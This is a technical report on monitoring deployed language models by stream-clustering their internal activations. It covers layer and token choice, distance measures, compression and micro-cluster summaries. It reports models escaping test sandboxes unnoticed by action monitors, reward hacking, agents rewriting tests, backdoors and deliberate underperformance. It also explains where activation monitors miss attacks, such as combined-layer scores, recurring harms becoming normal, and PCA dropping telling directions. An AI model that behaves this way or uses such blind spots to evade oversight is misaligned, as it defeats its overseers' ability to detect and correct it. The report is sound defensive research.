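# Streaming clustering of activations for monitoring deployed language models

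## What activation monitoring is and what stream clustering would add

Activation monitoring means reading a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it runs, and using them to judge what it is doing. Operators of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, supervise them mostly through the text of users' requests, the model's answers and the commands it issues. Activations are a second source of evidence, available to anyone who runs the model on their own hardware. Data-mining researchers have built stream clustering algorithms since the early 2000s. These algorithms sort an endless sequence of measurements into groups while reading each measurement only once.

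Combining activation monitoring with stream clustering would give a monitor that learns a model's ordinary internal states from live traffic. It would raise an alarm when a new state fits none of them, or when the overall mix of states starts to shift. Nobody would have to list the possible harms in advance. However, the monitor would measure only how unusual a state is, which is different from how harmful it is.

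### From tokens to activations

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information between positions, so the vector for "bank" can include information from the word "river" earlier in the sentence. A feed-forward module then works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the existing vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream. Researchers typically sample activations there, as *Watch the Weights* (2025) notes. After the last layer, the model turns the last position's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

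Attention in these models runs only backwards, so a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. They stay fixed once the model has computed them, which helps a monitor keep up with the conversation.

A text of T tokens yields, at every layer, a table with T rows and d columns, where d is the width of the model. *In Machina N400* (2025), a study of how the small model Phi-2 processes sentences that end in a nonsensical word, collected one such table from each of 32 layers. Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, also has 32 layers, and its width is 4,096, so one token produces 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers. Nobody fully knows what these numbers represent, but a monitor can still use their geometry to the extent that the model produces nearby vectors for inputs it processes similarly.

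### Why an operator might want more than text

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), operators typically have one frontier model review another's actions and chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. This works well as long as the monitored model has to write its reasoning down.

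Models need to write out their reasoning less and less. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), AISI's technical report of 2 December, found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) relayed the figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). With no written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Both numbers estimate how hard the problems are, not how long the model ran. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which used a broader set of tasks, separately put the model at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wide margin because Astra was close to the limit of what the test could measure. Using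 data up to April 2026, the same group had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

Monitoring actions alone does not fill the gap. AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which restrict what an agent can access, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 凤凰网 reported, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

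Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI concluded in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models will continue to become harder to monitor through their reasoning text as they scale. They based this on two proxies they acknowledge are imperfect, and they name actions and activations as other things to monitor.

The argument for monitoring activations is that reasoning missing from the text still happens in them. But a monitor may not be able to extract the information that activations contain. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) describes the hope that hidden states encode a model's unspoken objectives, but also cites recent studies in which predictors built on activations did not consistently outperform predictors that saw only text.

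An activation monitor could be worth adding to a text classifier even if it is no more accurate. The 2024 paper *Activation Monitoring* found that simple classifiers on activations performed about as well as strong text classifiers and that the two made uncorrelated errors. If each misses 10% of harmful requests and the misses are independent, 1% get past both.

### Probes and unsupervised monitors

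Operators usually read activations with a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to detect one property. The simplest version subtracts the average activation over harmless examples from the average over harmful ones, then scores each new activation by its projection onto the resulting direction. Logistic regression and shallow neural networks are common alternatives.

A probe requires examples of the behavior it is meant to detect. One such behavior is reward hacking, in which a model earns its score through a shortcut without doing the intended task. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) fine-tuned one version of a model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking. It ran both on identical prompts, recorded their residual-stream activations token by token, and trained a classifier to tell the hacking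 runs from the ordinary ones. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire also built probes for this one harm after finding a clear internal signal of it.

All of this requires someone to know the harm already and have examples of it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) lists behaviours that may not meet this requirement: backdoors triggered by a secret phrase, deliberate underperformance in tests, and censorship that starts only on certain topics. An unsupervised monitor needs no examples of these behaviours, because it learns only what normal data look like. The paper's method fine-tunes a public model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on a small set of harmless texts, then scores each new prompt by how much the two models' activations still differ. *Layerwise Convergence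 Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) uses 200 clean examples to measure how much a model's vectors normally change from one layer to the next, and flags requests whose changes fall too far outside that range.

The drawback of unsupervised monitoring is that its alarms are less specific. An alarm from a reward-hacking probe tells the reviewer what to check for, whereas one from an unsupervised monitor shows only that the item differs from the reference set, the data from which the monitor learned normal behaviour. *Hodoscope* (2026), a system that examines agents' actions rather than their activations, defines unsupervised monitoring as finding candidates for human review, without judging whether they are misbehaviour. It measures success by how many actions a person must read before reaching the first confirmed problem.

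*Watch the Weights* raises a harder objection, that clustering methods struggle to isolate anomalies when they are rare, as they are in real traffic. This objection applies most to methods that need the bad items to form their own cluster. A monitor that flags whatever fits no existing cluster can detect a single bad item, but only if that item lies far from the rest.

### Activations as a data stream

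Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, each of 1,000 tokens, on an 8-billion-parameter model of the same shape as Llama-3-8B. This imaginary service will be the running example throughout. It processes 10 billion tokens a day, or about 116,000 a second. At two bytes per number, the activations add up as follows:

| What the operator records | Vectors per day | Data per day |
|---|---|---|
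| Every token, all 32 layers | 320 billion | 2.6 petabytes |
| Every token, one layer | 10 billion | 82 terabytes |
| One token per request, one layer | 10 million | 82 gigabytes |

The data in the last row would fit on a laptop, but most data centres would soon run out of space for the data in the first row, because the same amount arrives every day.

Data like these form a stream, which has no end and whose contents change over time. An algorithm can usually read each item only once. Familiar clustering algorithms such as k-means are batch methods, which run over a complete dataset, so they suit streams badly. *DANTE* (2020), which presents a framework for monitoring darknet traffic, says that batch methods give the best clusters but cannot follow trends. Methods that compare all pairs of points are also slow, because even the smallest option in the table produces 10 million vectors a day,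 which make 50 trillion pairs.

Because a stream changes, the word "abnormal" can cover at least three different things.

An anomaly is a single item that lies far from the data the monitor treats as normal. A harmless request can be an anomaly if the service rarely receives anything like it. For example, a user who pastes in a medieval Occitan poem and asks for its metre may well produce one.

Drift is a change over time in the distribution of the whole stream. In the week before a tax deadline, a third of all requests might concern tax forms, which is an unusual share even though each request is ordinary. Drift can also reverse and recur, as tax season does every year, and *DANTE* criticises common stream-clustering algorithms because they cannot tell a returning cluster from a new one.

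Misbehaviour is conduct that the operator would not permit, such as a coding agent rewriting the tests so that its broken program passes. The agent's activations may be anomalous when it does this. But if agents on the service do it every day, or did it in the data that the operator took as normal, the activations may fall in the middle of a large, familiar cluster. The monitor would then raise no alert, even though it was working as designed, because it flags only anomalies.

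### Measures of error

Tests of monitors often report detection rate, false positive rate, and precision. Suppose 10 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and a monitor raises an alarm on 8 of those 10 and on 100 of the 9,990 harmless requests. Its detection rate, the share of harmful requests that raise an alarm, is 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that raise an alarm, is about 1%. Its precision, the share of alarms raised by harmful requests, is 8 out of 108, or about 7%.

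Precision depends on how common harmful requests are. If 1,000 of the 10,000 requests were harmful, a monitor with the same two rates would raise 800 correct alarms and 90 false ones, for a precision of about 90%. Laboratory tests often contain a much higher share of harmful requests than real traffic does.

AUROC, the fourth measure, applies to detectors that give each item a score. It is the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It does not depend on a threshold or on how rare the harm is, which makes it useful for comparing detectors. It is a rather poor guide to whether to deploy one, because a detector with a good AUROC can still miss most harmful items at the very low false positive rates a busy service needs.

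False positive rates per token and per request are also not comparable. If a monitor has a false positive rate of 0.1% per token and errors are independent across tokens, a harmless request of 1,000 tokens has a 63% chance of raising at least one alarm (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Real errors tend to bunch together, so the true figure would be lower.

### The proposed monitor in five steps

For each request in the running example, the monitor would do roughly this:

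1. Capture a vector. Software beside the model copies the 4,096 numbers at one layer and one token. Min and colleagues use the last token of the prompt, which lets their detector decide before the model has produced any output.
2. Compress it. A fixed transformation reduces the 4,096 numbers to perhaps a few dozen, which makes comparison cheaper and, if the operator chooses well, removes variation that has nothing to do with behaviour.
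3. Compare it with stored clusters. The monitor keeps no old vectors. It keeps micro-clusters, small groups of similar points that it stores only as running totals, from which it can compute each group's centre and radius. It measures the distance from the new vector to each centre.
4. Update the clusters. If the nearest micro-cluster can absorb the vector, the monitor adds the vector to that cluster's totals. Otherwise the vector starts a micro-cluster of its own. *On the Runtime-Efficacy Trade-off of Anomaly Detection Techniques for Real-Time Streaming Data* (2017) describes how DenStream, a well-known algorithm of this type, holds anomalous micro-clusters apart from established ones, lets the weight of old observations fade, and deletes clusters that have faded too far.
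5. Raise or withhold an alarm. A vector far from every established cluster triggers one. So might a new cluster that grows quickly, or a shift in the balance among the old ones.

Stream clustering would add steps 3 and 4 to a detector like that of Min and colleagues, whose definition of normal stays fixed after the first 200 examples. A streaming monitor could adapt to the tax season without being recalibrated. It would also retain information across requests, so twenty odd prompts from twenty accounts, which might each look like noise, could together form a small, tight cluster that was not there the day before. But because the monitor keeps updating, a harm that recurs often enough will also form an established cluster, and the monitor will then treat it as normal.

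### How close published systems come

As of early December 2026, no published work describes this full design running on the activations of a deployed language model. The closest system, described in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), clusters embeddings of requests, which are vectors that represent the meaning of the text, instead of activations. It is designed to catch attackers who split a harmful job among many accounts so that each conversation looks innocent. The monitor compares each request's embedding with the centres of existing clusters. A close match updates the nearest cluster, and a poor match starts a new one. When enough suspicious requests from different accounts collect in one cluster, a language model reads them together and decides whether they belong to an attack. In simulated traffic, this caught distributed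 attacks about 30% earlier than standard monitors and added negligible delay for roughly 99% of requests, though the advantage narrowed as the volume of harmless traffic grew very large.

These results are good evidence that clusters can track a stream of requests at speed, but they support clustering activations only by analogy. In most of the experiments, the vectors came from an outside embedding model, so they describe what a text is about and contain no information about how the monitored model processed it. The system also isn't unsupervised in the sense used here, because a conventional safety monitor first gives each request a suspicion score and the clusters then pool those scores.

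Min and colleagues' detector reads a running model's hidden states and needs no labelled examples of harm, but it has no clusters and never updates. The case for combining such a detector with stream clustering therefore rests largely on tests of the separate parts and on experience with other kinds of data. Evidence from live use is scarce even for ordinary monitoring of machine-learning systems. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Forty-five offered no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and nine evaluated monitoring in live production. The lack of evaluation was especially clear for generative AI, where most of the evidence came from outside the academic literature and from vendors' own claims.

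## Turning model activations into vectors that can be compared

A clustering algorithm will group any set of vectors by any distance measure, so what the monitor can detect depends heavily on choices the operator makes before clustering starts. The operator has to pick a layer, pick or combine tokens, decide which requests to compare, and choose a distance measure. Each choice discards information, and no clustering algorithm can find a harm that shows up only in the discarded information.

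### Choosing a layer

The design that takes the least compute reads only one layer. Researchers who build probes usually try many layers and keep the one where the probe does best. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) chose layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a probe on most of the labelled examples and tests it on the rest. An unsupervised monitor has no labelled examples for comparing layers, so its operator must either guess which layer to use or read several.

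Guessing which layer to read is risky because different attacks affect different layers. Min and colleagues found preliminary evidence that jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, disturb the first six layers most. Prompt injections, instructions hidden in material the model reads, had their strongest effect around layers 9 to 25. Backdoors tended to appear later, but the best single layer for detecting one ranged from 3 to 45 depending on the model and the attack. One backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B got past the detector 70% of the time when the researchers read only the third layer from the end, but never when they combined all layers.

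Combining layers can also make attacks harder to detect. On Llama-3-8B, the combined score missed 30% of the attacks from another backdoor, while the single late layer missed 0.5%. Ordinary variation at 31 other layers obscured the strong signal at one layer.

### Choosing tokens

The last token of the prompt is a convenient place to read activations. In a chat model it is usually part of a fixed marker that opens the model's turn, so differences between two vectors taken there come from the preceding text rather than from the token itself. But the vector contains nothing about what happens during the answer. If a coding agent begins a task honestly and starts rewriting the tests 400 tokens later, the vector is the same as if it had stayed honest.

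To cover a whole prompt or answer, the monitor can read every token separately or pool them into one vector. For S tokens with activations a₁ to a_S, the common options are:

| Pooling | Resulting vector | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | a_S | Anything the model did not carry forward to the end |
| Mean | (a₁ + … + a_S) / S | A short episode in a long text |
| Maximum | The largest value in each coordinate | Strong negative values, and how often a value occurred |

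No option works best in every case. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) scored sentences for environmental, social and governance content. The last token worked best for environmental content, and the maximum worked best for social and governance content, perhaps because those tasks were harder and depended on a few strong signals. The maximum is also more sensitive to outliers. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a study of probes that detect models' errors, tried both the last token and the mean because deeper models may spread the signal over many positions. Each activation includes information from earlier tokens, but *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that the model compresses and filters that information, so pooling can recover information that no single position retains.

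The attention probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) learn to calculate a weight for each token from its activation, then take a weighted average. Learning those weights requires labelled examples, so an unsupervised monitor can't do the same, but it could still leave out positions that are mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a method for reading concepts from activations by clustering the activations at each layer and, in effect, discarding the clusters that gave poor readings. However, they clustered offline and for interpretation, and positions that are useless for reading concepts may still be useful for detecting anomalies.

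The order of averaging and scoring also matters. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) scores every token and then averages the scores. For a linear probe with direction θ, the order makes no difference, because the average of θ·a over all token activations a equals the dot product of θ with the average activation. The order can change a distance score, however. If one token lies 10 units to the left of normal and another lies 10 units to the right, their average vector is normal, but their average distance from normal is 10. Scoring each token first is therefore safer, but it requires a comparison for every token instead of one for the whole text.

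A compromise is to average over short windows and keep the highest result, as one design in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* does. Averaging over 1,000 tokens would dilute a 50-token episode twentyfold, but a 50-token window would preserve it.

### Raw activations or differences between layers

Because each layer adds its output to a running sum, the difference between adjacent layers is exactly what one layer contributed:

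δ_ℓ = h_(ℓ+1) − h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ. Of the 16 signals Min and colleagues tried on Llama-3-8B, this difference best separated backdoored requests from clean ones, with an average gap of 2.2 standard deviations. Subtraction removes whatever earlier layers added and later layers left unchanged, which is useful when a few large, constant values dominate the raw vector.

That can also be a drawback. Suppose layer 5 makes the running sum unusual, and every later layer adds an ordinary contribution. The raw activation could still be unusual at layer 20, but the difference would be unusual only at layer 5.

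### Separating traffic by language, task and length

Whether a request is unusual depends on which requests it is compared with. Min and colleagues found that generic instructions did not work as a reference set for an email assistant or for questions about code, so they had to calibrate on examples from each setting.

Suppose 95% of the requests in the running example are in English and 0.1% are in Welsh. If the monitor measures every request's distance from one common centre, ordinary Welsh requests may raise alarms all day, while an attack in English could be far from normal English requests and still lie closer to the centre than the Welsh ones. A separate reference set for each group of similar requests would fix this, but 20 languages, 10 kinds of task and 4 length bands make 800 groups. The average group would receive 12,500 requests a day, and the rarest might receive none.

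Splitting also hides drift in the mix of requests, such as a sudden surge in Welsh, unless the operator also tracks the size of each group. Clustering can do some of the splitting without labels, since Welsh requests may form their own clusters. But it splits by whatever differs most, which may be formatting.

Prompt length needs to be checked separately, because a detector that appears to find attacks may only be detecting long prompts. Min and colleagues compared matched prompts with and without an injection. In all eight settings, pairs with larger increases in length had smaller increases in the score. The injection's effect was three to seven times larger after they controlled for length, so length had been masking part of the signal in their comparison.

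### Euclidean and cosine distance

The most familiar measure is Euclidean distance, the straight line between two vectors a and b:

d(a, b) = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + … + (a_d − b_d)²]

Euclidean distance gives a one-unit difference the same weight in every coordinate. This works badly in many language models, because a few very large coordinates can dominate the distance. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest activations in recent open models across 5,000 texts. They ranged from the hundreds in the Qwen3.5 family to about 700,000 in Gemma-3-27B. Of the 24 models in the main analysis, 20 had massive activations, meaning single coordinates whose absolute value is above 100 and also more than 1,000 times the median absolute value in the same vector.

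In Qwen3-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 coordinates, the largest coordinate in one vector had a size of 17,664, while the median size was 3.14. If the other 4,095 coordinates all had that median size, reversing the sign of every one of them would move the vector a distance of 6.28 × √4,095, or about 402. Changing the largest coordinate by 2.3% would move it about as far.

How much massive activations distort a comparison depends on which tokens the monitor compares. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces these activations to one layer, after which the residual stream carries them to later layers, and finds that the tokens carrying them have very similar properties across inputs. If two vectors share the same large value, subtraction cancels it. But the value often appears only at the first token of a text, which distorts averages. Suppose one coordinate is 10,000 at the first token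 and 1 everywhere else. Its mean is about 101 in a text of 100 tokens and about 11 in a text of 1,000, so a monitor using the mean would mostly sort requests by length. Leaving the first token out of the mean avoids this.

A better architecture probably won't remove the problem. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave small models a separate, protected channel for their answer, and the same first-token outlier formed inside it. The severity of the problem also depends on more than model size. Chen and colleagues found peaks 14 to 23 times lower in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward modules, than in comparable models without that design. They also found that instruction tuning mostly compressed the peaks in late layers, so an operator who updates a model should measure its scales again. Doing so takes fairly little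 data, since in the four models they checked, the peak's standard deviation across repeated samples of 1,000 texts was about 10% or less.

Cosine distance compares only the directions of two vectors:

d(a, b) = 1 − (a·b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of a. The distance ranges from 0 for vectors that point the same way to 2 for opposites. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) tests a simple probe that takes a vector's cosine similarity to the average harmful example and subtracts its similarity to the average harmless one. An unsupervised monitor would have only the harmless average.

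Euclidean distance cancels a large value that two vectors share, but cosine distance doesn't. In the Qwen3-8B illustration, two vectors with the same massive coordinate and opposite signs in every other coordinate have a cosine distance of only 0.0003. Subtracting the average vector from both before computing the distance would help.

Ignoring length can also discard meaning. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a steering vector, which is added to activations to change a model's behaviour. Adding the same direction at four different lengths steered the model towards four different tasks, yet cosine distance would treat the four additions as identical. Hewitt optimised the vector for this, so the experiment shows that models can respond to length in this way, but not that they commonly do so in ordinary use. Hewitt, however, rejects the objection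 that optimised vectors are less natural than averages of activations.

### Mahalanobis distance and shrinkage

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a vector x lies from the mean μ, relative to how much the data normally vary in that direction:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

The covariance matrix Σ contains the variance of each coordinate and how each pair of coordinates varies together. The diagonal version drops the pairs and divides each coordinate by its own standard deviation σᵢ:

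D(x) = √[((x₁ − μ₁)/σ₁)² + … + ((x_d − μ_d)/σ_d)²]

This stops a coordinate from dominating just because its values are large, but it cannot detect unusual combinations of values. Suppose two coordinates have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.9, so that they usually rise and fall together. Both (2, 2) and (2, −2) have a diagonal distance of 2.8 from the mean. With the full matrix, the distance is 2.1 for (2, 2) and 8.9 for (2, −2), because the second point breaks the usual pattern.

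Σ is hard to estimate. For 4,096 coordinates it has about 8.4 million distinct entries. A sample of 200 vectors varies in at most 199 directions, so the estimated variance in the remaining 3,897 is exactly zero. The estimated matrix then has no inverse, so the formula can't be used. Even with somewhat more than 4,096 samples, many of the estimated variances are far too small, so harmless deviations in those directions get very large scores.

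Shrinkage mixes the sample covariance S with a simpler matrix:

Σ̂ = (1 − λ)S + λmI

Here m is the average variance, I is the identity matrix, and λ lies between 0 and 1. If m is 1 and λ is 0.1, a direction with an estimated variance of zero gets a variance of 0.1, so a deviation of one unit counts as about 3 standard deviations instead of infinitely many. The economists Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf showed how to use the data to estimate the λ that minimises the expected squared error of Σ̂.

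Min and colleagues avoid most of this problem. They use the diagonal formula to turn each layer's 4,096 differences into one score, standardise the scores, and apply Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage only to the covariance between layers. For a model with 32 layers, that matrix has 528 distinct entries, a much more reasonable number to estimate from 200 examples. The final score responds to unusual combinations of scores across layers, but not to unusual combinations of coordinates within a layer.

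A busy service might collect ten million vectors a day, which is enough to estimate a full covariance matrix at one layer. But the 30 members of a micro-cluster are too few, so a monitor that estimates a separate covariance matrix for each cluster would need shrinkage again. It could reasonably shrink each new cluster's matrix towards the covariance of the whole stream, which is at least realistic for activations.

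### Why distances become similar in high dimensions

Rescaling leaves another problem, distance concentration, in which points are all roughly equally far apart. Assigning a point to its nearest cluster then means little. Suppose that the 4,096 coordinates are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The distance between two random points averages about 90.5, with a standard deviation of only 1. Among a million points, the nearest to a given point would be about 86 away and the farthest about 95.

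This can hide a strong anomaly. In the same imaginary data, the squared distance from the centre averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of 90.5. Shifting one coordinate by 10 of its own standard deviations would be obvious in that coordinate alone, but it adds about 100 to the squared distance, barely more than its standard deviation. With only 40 coordinates, the standard deviation of the squared distance would be 8.9, and the same shift would stand out.

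The coordinates of real activations are correlated, so activations behave as if they had fewer dimensions. If the variances along the data's principal directions are v₁, v₂ and so on, the effective number of dimensions for distance concentration is (v₁ + v₂ + …)² / (v₁² + v₂² + …). Distances concentrate much less when a few directions hold most of the variance. This doesn't necessarily help the monitor, since those directions may be the ones with massive activations.

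### Compressing the vectors

Random projection reduces the number of dimensions in each vector by multiplying it by a matrix of random numbers. To get k dimensions, the operator draws the matrix entries from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/k, which preserves squared distances on average. The method needs no training data. Because the matrix never changes, today's vectors remain comparable with last month's clusters.

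The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma says how many dimensions are enough. For n points, a projection exists that keeps every squared distance between them within a factor of 1 ± ε if

k ≥ 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

For a million points and 20% distortion, 4 ln n is 55.26 and the denominator is 0.01733, so k is about 3,190. Reducing 4,096 dimensions to 3,190 is hardly worthwhile. For the 10 million requests in a day, k rises to about 3,720.

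In practice, far fewer dimensions may be enough. The bound holds for even the worst of about 500 billion pairs, for any data. For a typical pair, the relative error in the squared distance is about √(2/k), or 10% at 200 dimensions. A monitor also compares each vector with perhaps a few thousand cluster centres rather than with every other vector. If the data lie close to a flat surface with only a few dozen dimensions, the required k depends more on the surface's dimension than on the number of points.

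Random projection saves computation, but it does not identify the coordinates that matter. It preserves misleading distances as faithfully as useful ones, so a massive activation still dominates unless the operator rescales the coordinates first. Projection also does not fix concentration. If the imaginary data above are randomly projected to 40 dimensions, the squared distance still averages about 4,096, but its standard deviation grows to about 916, which makes the anomaly that added 100 even harder to find.

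Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses its directions from the data, keeping those with the most variance. Ordinary PCA needs the whole dataset. Incremental PCA stores only a running mean, the best k directions so far, and the variance along each. When a batch arrives, it combines the batch with the stored directions, recomputes the best k, and deletes the batch. If the directions change, old cluster centres no longer use the same coordinates as new vectors, so the operator has to convert the centres to the new coordinates or keep the directions fixed for a while.

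How far PCA can compress activations depends on the model. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that where middle layers have very large activations, as in Qwen2.5-1.5B, one or two components account for 50 to 90% of the variance. Models whose activations grow gradually, such as Llama-3-8B, need hundreds. When one or two components account for most of the variance, they may mostly describe outliers, so an operator could easily overestimate how well PCA has compressed the activations.

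PCA keeps the directions with the most variance, so it can also discard directions that a monitor needs. Min and colleagues report that the most telling anomalies in their tests appeared in low-variance dimensions, where clean requests hardly differ from one another. Suppose clean requests have a standard deviation of 100 along one direction and 0.1 along another. A harmful request that lies 1 unit from the mean along the second direction is 10 standard deviations away, but PCA discards that direction because it contributes almost nothing to the total variance. Rescaling before PCA reduces this risk. The monitor can also record how much of each vector PCA left out, which is ‖x − μ‖² minus the squared length of the compressed vector. But this number is a sum over thousands of minor directions, so concentration can hide the anomaly there too.

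### Sparse features and neurons as coordinates

Individual coordinates of the residual stream have no obvious meaning. A popular explanation is superposition, the idea that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. To separate the concepts, researchers train sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. A monitor could cluster activations by their feature values instead of their raw coordinates. But the autoencoder is a second model to train and run, and it reconstructs activations imperfectly. It might fail to reconstruct the part of an activation that reflects a rare behaviour missing from its training data.

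Using neurons as features requires no second model. Neurons are the hidden units of the feed-forward modules, and each adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) went further and argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job when their positive and negative activations are counted separately. The audits behind this estimate are preliminary, and it depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job.

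In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic research fellows Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a compatible result by studying neurons' outputs. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires for two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel, but adds "John" in both cases. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which would make it easier to compare evidence from different depths.

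Despite these findings, each coordinate of the residual stream may not represent a single feature. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that models compress features together in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because interference everywhere would create too much noise. If this is right, recording neuron activations might work better for monitoring than recording the residual vectors most detectors use.

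Even after the weakest values are dropped, a large model's neuron activations can have far more non-zero entries than its residual vector has coordinates. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, zeroed the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest.

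Sparse vectors also need a suitable distance measure. If two requests activate completely different neurons, the cosine distance between their vectors is 1, whether or not the requests are about related subjects. Grouping neurons with similar outputs might help, but the interpretability results concern individual neurons and do not show that distances between whole neuron vectors separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

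Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, provide the closest practical evidence. They detected harmful text with neurons chosen from descriptions of what the neurons respond to and write, without training on labelled examples. This generally worked better than keyword or similarity search, though usually less well than trained classifiers. Someone still had to decide which harm to look for. For an unsupervised monitor, neurons may be more useful after an alarm, when a reviewer could read descriptions of the most unusual ones instead of having only an unexplained distance to start from.

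## Clustering a stream in one pass

After the operator has chosen a layer, a token, a distance measure and a level of compression, each request reaches the monitor as one vector. In the running example, about 116 vectors arrive every second. A stream-clustering algorithm uses each vector to update its summaries and then deletes it, so the summaries are the only record of past traffic.

### Sequential k-means

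Ordinary k-means starts with k centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Every round rereads all the data. The sequential version reads each point once. When a point x arrives, the algorithm finds the nearest centre c, adds one to that cluster's count n, and moves the centre part of the way towards x:

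c ← c + (x − c)/n

If four points have a mean of 10 and the fifth is 20, the centre moves to 10 + 10/5 = 12, which is the mean of all five. The steps shrink as the number of points, n, grows, so the millionth point moves the centre only a millionth of the way towards it. An operator who wants the centres to follow changing traffic can replace 1/n with a constant such as 0.01, and then each new point reduces the influence of the older points by 1%.

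For a monitor, the main fault of this method is that it assigns every point to a cluster, however far away the point is. The result also depends on the order of arrival. With k = 2 and the first two points as the initial centres, the order 0, 10, 1, 11 gives the clusters {0, 1} and {10, 11}. With the order 0, 1, 10, 11, the second centre starts at 1, moves to 5.5 and then to about 7.3, and the clusters are {0} and {1, 10, 11}. Aggarwal, Han and colleagues point out in *A Framework for Clustering Evolving Data Streams* (2003) that once such a method has merged two centres, it has no informative way to split them when later data require it.

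### Running totals in place of points

To turn a point away, an algorithm needs to know how far each cluster extends as well as where its centre is. Zhang, Ramakrishnan and Livny, in *BIRCH*, showed in 1996 that three running totals are enough: the number of points N, their linear sum LS (a vector), and the sum of their squared lengths SS. From these,

centre = LS/N

radius = √(SS/N − ‖LS/N‖²)

The points (1, 2) and (3, 2) give N = 2, LS = (4, 4) and SS = 5 + 13 = 18. The centre is (2, 2) and the radius is √(9 − 8) = 1. The algorithm can then add the point (2, 5) using only these totals, without the first two points. The totals become N = 3, LS = (6, 9) and SS = 47, so the centre moves to (2, 3) and the radius grows to √(15.67 − 13) = 1.63.

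Two clusters can be merged by adding their summaries. A second cluster with the points (6, 2) and (8, 2) has N = 2, LS = (14, 4) and SS = 108. Adding these to the first cluster's values gives N = 5, LS = (20, 13) and SS = 155. The merged cluster therefore has a centre of (4, 2.6) and a radius of 2.87, the same values as those calculated directly from all five points.

A micro-cluster's summary takes the same space no matter how many points it covers. If the operator has compressed the activations to 50 dimensions, each summary consists of 52 numbers, and a thousand summaries fit in less than half a megabyte.

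The "radius" is a root-mean-square distance, a kind of average, so some points can lie beyond it. For example, the point (2, 5) is 2 units from the final centre of its cluster, whose radius is 1.63. The totals are not enough to recover the maximum distance.

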